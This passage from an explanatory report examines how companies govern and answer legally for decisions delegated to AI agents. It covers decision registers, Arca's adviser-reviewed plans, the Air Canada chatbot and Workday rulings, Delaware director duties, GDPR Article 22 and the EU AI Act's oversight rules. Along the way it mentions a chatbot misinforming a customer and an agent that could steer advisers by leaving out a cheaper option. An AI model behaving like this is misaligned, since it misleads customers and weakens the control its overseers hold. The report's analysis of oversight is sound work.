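Deloitte suggests classifying decisions in advance and giving each class an owner, limits and a required speed. It cites Amazon's distinction between "one-way doors", which are decisions that are hard to reverse, and "two-way doors", which are decisions a company can make quickly because it can undo them. The resulting list can serve as a decision register. For refunds, the factory's register might record that the director owns the policy, the agent may pay up to $100 per request and $80,000 per day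 (it normally handles about $55,000 of requests per day), and the approval expires in six months.

A register should also record when people disagree with an agent. An enterprise architect interviewed by People Managing People said that companies usually keep a record of the final outcome but not always of the disagreement. The article suggests picking three important workflows and counting how often someone overruled the AI in the past six months. The reasons matter as well as the count. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of repeated domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. It isn't clear from that figure alone whether the officers had good reason to trust the system or were simply deferring to it, but a record of their reasons and the later outcomes could show which.

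### Plans that an agent cannot carry out

*The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)* (Neely, 2026) describes how agents at the wealth manager Arca spend up to ten days working out where a client's money is and preparing a plan, for example to pay a tax bill. The agents cannot move money, sell assets or write to the client, so Arca does not rely on them to respect a written limit. When the plan is ready, an adviser reviews it, makes any changes and carries it out. The company keeps a log of every action by a person or an agent.

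The software blocks these actions, so the agents cannot perform them even if an adviser is tired or distracted. This protects clients from an unauthorized transfer, but not from a bad plan that the adviser approves. Neely warns that an adviser who receives a finished plan is choosing among options that the agent has already selected and ranked. For example, an agent could recommend selling shares to pay the tax bill and leave out a cheaper loan. The adviser would still have formal authority over the decision but little real control.

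Arca could test for this by having an adviser prepare some plans without seeing the agent's versions, then comparing the two. Arca's Aman Singh described the system in an interview but gave no error rates. His account is evidence that a firm can design its work this way, but not that clients get better plans as a result.

### How many firms have these arrangements

Most companies seem to have only some of these controls. In Deloitte's survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, 21% reported a mature system for governing agents. Such a system includes live monitoring, a full record of agents' actions, and clear rules about which decisions need human approval. Respondents judged their own organizations, and all worked directly on AI programmes, so the true share could be lower.

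Dataiku also commissioned a survey of 900 chief executives in February 2026, which it published as *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026). About half required human approval for business-critical decisions, and 34% would not let AI make any decision without it. The table adds results from Dataiku's earlier survey of data executives.

| Arrangement | Share that has it | Who answered |
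|---|---|---|
| Mature governance of agents | 21% | Business and technology leaders (Deloitte) |
| Human approval for business-critical decisions | 51% | Chief executives (Dataiku) |
| Live monitoring of every agent | 25% | Chief information officers (Dataiku) |
| Agents must always show their work before approval | 19% | Data executives (Dataiku) |
| Full traceability of agents' decisions | 5% | Data executives (Dayanand, on Dataiku's survey) |

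If these figures are roughly right, companies require human approval much more often than they give approvers the evidence they need to decide well. But different people answered for different companies, so the table cannot show how many companies require approval without providing that evidence. Some companies may also be doing better than the table implies, because an agent that only sorts emails hardly needs full traceability.

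Many more leaders are aware of the problem than are confident in a solution. Another Deloitte survey covered more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders. Of these, 64% considered AI's role in decision-making very important to their success, but only 5% thought their organization was leading in it.

None of these surveys measured how many companies have an executive approve an agent's policy rather than its individual decisions, or how often an executive has refused to sign. A company that records disagreements could count the refusals in its own files.

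## Who answers in law for a decision made by an agent

An executive's signature can settle who must explain a decision inside the company, but courts use other rules to decide who must pay for it. An agent owns nothing and cannot be sued, so liability falls on the company that used it, the company that supplied it, or the people who run them. (Lawyers already use "agent" for a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under its control. "Legal agent" here keeps that older meaning apart from the software.)

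### The company that uses the agent

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

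In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

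Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to find that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Because a claimant must prove carelessness, the ruling does not make companies liable for every wrong answer their software gives. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might argue that it took reasonable care. Air Canada, however, gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and it did not produce the contract terms it relied on.

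The small-claims ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not bind other courts, and the chatbot in that case only gave information, while employees refused the refund. But Sookman (2024) sees the ruling as a small extension of older law on pre-programmed tools. The same reasoning should apply to an agent that can also grant or refuse the refund, since the company has given it more authority than Air Canada gave its chatbot.

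A contract can bind a company even if the company was not careless. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, two companies' programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If a fault makes the hypothetical factory's agent order $200,000 of bearings overnight, the supplier can probably hold the factory to the orders. An internal spending limit is unlikely to help the factory if the supplier had no reason to know about it.

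A buyer can sometimes escape a contract if the seller knew that the buyer was making a mistake, but a seller's knowledge is harder to establish when a program made the sale. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trader's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract. The court looked at what the programmer had known and found no intention to exploit a mistake. The programs in that case did exactly what their code prescribed, but a language-model agent may agree to a price that its developer never considered, so the developer's state of mind may be a poor guide to what the seller knew.

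Some American states restrict the use of AI as a legal defence. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence to a lawsuit that the system caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

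### The company that supplies the software

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers, as Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent*.

American laws against discrimination at work cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally or acted as an employment agency. But she let him pursue the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent and that its software had a "disparate impact", meaning it disadvantaged a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. She reasoned that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than merely applying the employers'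 criteria. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Lin looked for real authority as well as formal authority.

A legal agent works under the control of whoever engaged it, which is a difficulty for this theory because employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang argues that a right of control is enough, even if employers seldom use it. They can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. On this view, a vendor is a legal agent if it scores applicants, but not if it only stores their applications.

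Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. On 10 November 2026, it asked Judge Lin not to let applicants sue as a class, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those people. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little by itself, because most job applications end that way, and the two groups of employers could still have rejected older applicants at different rates.

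In June 2026, Lin also held that a vendor is directly liable under California's own discrimination law for its part in a discriminatory decision, regardless of whether its customers are liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, as Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they cannot, HR Dive notes. All of these rulings concern which claims may proceed, and nobody has yet proved in the case that Workday's software discriminated.

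### What a Delaware board can hand over

The law assigns some decisions within a company to particular people. Many of America's largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be "a natural person". This excludes both software and other companies. A company's charter can transfer the board's powers to someone else, but only to a "person or persons".

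The law requires directors to be natural persons but does not explicitly require this of officers, such as the chief executive. A company must have the officers its bylaws or board prescribe, and enough of them to sign certain documents. References in the law to an officer's death and resignation suggest that legislators had people in mind. Anthropic's agent Seymour Cash would therefore face a clearer legal obstacle to becoming a director than to becoming chief executive. Giving an agent the title would still leave a gap in accountability, because it could not pay damages.

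Directors need not make every decision themselves. The law allows others to manage the business "under the direction of" the board, so employees can use an agent to buy bearings. The board can also give most of its powers to a committee whose members must all be directors. At companies founded since July 1996, a committee cannot change the bylaws or approve a matter on which the law requires shareholders to vote, such as most mergers in which the company is sold.

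The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection covers advice from any other person if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

An agent does not fit easily into any of these categories, because it is not an officer, an employee or a person. Its work might qualify indirectly if a finance director checks it and presents it as their own report, or if it becomes one of the company's records. A director who only asks an agent a question during a board meeting has a weaker claim to protection.

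### The duty to keep watch

A board that delegates must still try to find out whether the company is obeying the law. The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company whose illegal payments to doctors had cost it about $250 million. Delaware's Supreme Court later held that directors breach this duty if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. A shareholder has to prove that the directors acted in bad faith, which requires more than carelessness.

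That test is hard to meet, but shareholders sometimes get past the first stage. In 2019, the court allowed a claim to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. The directors of a lender whose agents decide loan applications could face a similar claim if they never asked whether those agents complied with discrimination law.

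Delaware's courts have been much less willing to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business loss than for failing to oversee legal compliance. In 2009, they dismissed oversight claims over Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages. Directors are therefore less likely to be held liable when an AI agent pays too much for bearings than when it breaks the law.

A 2023 ruling on McDonald's extended the duty to officers. Shareholders alleged that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must also gather information and report serious warnings to their superiors, usually within their own area of responsibility. It dismissed the case some weeks later because the shareholders had not shown that they could sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board. Under the ruling, a finance director responsible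 for a refund agent would still need a way to find out if it was unlawfully refusing claims, and would have to tell the chief executive or the board.

Agents' logs could make such cases easier to prove, since a log may record a problem months before anyone acts on it. However, an unread log does not show that an officer knew of the problem. A shareholder would have a stronger case if somebody had sent the officer a summary.

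### An acquisition on unanimous advice

Suppose the factory's owner is a Delaware company considering a $400 million cash purchase of a competitor. Five agents separately value the business, and all recommend buying it. The directors meet for 20 minutes, ask no questions and approve the deal. Two years later, the company writes off $250 million.

The approval is valid because natural persons voted for it. A shareholder who sues has to overcome the business judgement rule, under which courts presume that directors were honest, acted in good faith and informed themselves before they decided. These directors are vulnerable on whether they informed themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for agreeing to sell a company after a two-hour meeting. They had relied on the chief executive's 20-minute presentation without reading the merger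 agreement or asking how he had arrived at the price.

The factory's directors could reply that they relied on expert advice. This argument would be stronger if the finance director had reviewed and presented the agents' work than if the agents had reported straight to the board. Even then, Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) that a shareholder can defeat this defence by proving, for example, that the company did not choose the expert carefully, or that the directors overlooked something so obvious that no expert's advice could excuse them.

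If all five agents had relied on the same model or on the target's own sales forecast, their agreement would be weak evidence that the directors were well informed. Directors who did not know this might honestly have mistaken the agreement for five separate opinions. Such a mistake would be harder to believe if the company had already tested its agents and told the board how often they were wrong at the same time.

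Even if the directors were grossly negligent, they would probably not have to pay damages. Since 1986, Delaware has allowed companies to adopt a charter clause that frees directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have one. The clause does not cover bad faith or disloyalty, but one short meeting without questions is weak evidence of either.

The finance director who presented the agents' advice could owe damages even if the directors who accepted it do not. Delaware has allowed similar clauses for senior officers since 2022, but they do not cover claims brought on the company's behalf, and a claim that the company overpaid is usually brought that way.

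The directors could have reduced the risk by asking which assumptions all five agents shared, having someone argue against the purchase, and recording the answers in the minutes. They may not have needed to hire a bank, since the court in *Van Gorkom* did not treat an outside valuation as essential.

### Decisions about individuals in Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job would normally qualify, but refusing a $40 refund probably would not. The right belongs to individuals, so a company that loses a supply contract cannot use it.

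A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in December 2023, in a case about someone who was refused a loan after the German credit bureau SCHUFA gave the lender a score. SCHUFA argued, much as Workday does, that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

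The Court of Justice was concerned that people would otherwise have no effective protection, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

Uber cut off several drivers for suspected fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was more than symbolic. Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR, has since adopted a similar test. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

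Neither court set a percentage at which reliance on a machine becomes too strong. If a lender's agent recommended refusing 1,000 applicants and staff refused 990 of them, that rate alone would not settle whether staff relied on the agent too heavily. The lender would have a better defence if staff had seen the applicants' documents, could approve a loan without asking permission, and had recorded their reasons. Records showing that staff spent 20 seconds on each case would weaken that defence.

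### Oversight duties that start in December 2027

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those used for recruitment and most credit scoring of individuals. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and override or stop them. Under Article 26, companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

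The EU postponed these duties a few days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review confirms that this date covers AI used in employment and credit assessment. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In December 2026, a European company that uses an agent to rank job applicants must therefore comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not yet with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

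The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the delay, attributes it to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It also weakened an existing duty. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Since even trained reviewers miss many errors, a company that does only the minimum may have unprepared staff when the oversight duties begin.

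Most of the decisions that companies delegate to agents, including purchases and small refunds, are not on the Act's high-risk list, but Singapore's framework covers agents whatever they do. IMDA advises companies to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that oversight still works. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026 with more material on multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that more than 60 organizations had given feedback.

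| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Solely automated decisions with serious effects on individuals | High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Agents in any organization that deploys them |
| What people must be able to do | Reconsider a decision if the individual asks, in many cases | Understand, override or stop the system | Approve high-stakes or irreversible actions |
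| Safeguard against rubber-stamping | Courts can ignore token human involvement | Overseers need competence, training and authority | Companies audit their human oversight |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Stand-alone systems from December 2027 | Voluntary |

Singapore's approach is closer to how agents work, because one agent might handle a harmless request and an irreversible payment within a minute. But ignoring the framework carries no penalty in itself, whereas breaching Article 26 can eventually bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In a lawsuit, a judge might still use the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

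### Where a signature changes who is liable

A company's liability to outsiders usually depends little on whether someone inside the company approved the decision. The factory owes its supplier for an order whether or not a manager saw it. Air Canada would have been responsible for its chatbot's answer even if a vice president had approved it, though records of careful testing might have helped the airline argue that it was not negligent. An employer cannot defeat a disparate-impact claim just by having a recruiter approve the software's ranking, because such a claim does not depend on intent.

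Approval matters more when a legal rule depends on how a decision was reached. A lender can take a loan refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person genuinely decide it. Directors are much harder to sue over an acquisition if they questioned it before voting. Sarbanes-Oxley certification and Britain's Senior Managers Regime go further by making named executives personally answerable.

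A signature can also affect how two companies share liability. Workday has a stronger argument that it did not take part in the decision if an employer's recruiters read every application and decide for themselves than if they reject everyone with a low score. An employer that wants its supplier to share liability therefore has an incentive to show how little its own staff decided.

Existing law leaves several questions about agents unanswered. *Quoine* does not settle whose knowledge counts when an agent agrees to terms that its developer could not have predicted. *SCHUFA* concerned one score from one company, so it offers limited guidance on a refusal produced by several suppliers' agents, none of which was decisive. Delaware's statute does not specify whether directors may rely on an agent's report that no officer has checked.

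The next stage of Mobley's case may show how hard it is to prove who made a decision. Lin will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the applicants can sue together. Workday contends that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's role only job by job. If Lin agrees, applicants may have to prove separately that the software influenced each rejection.
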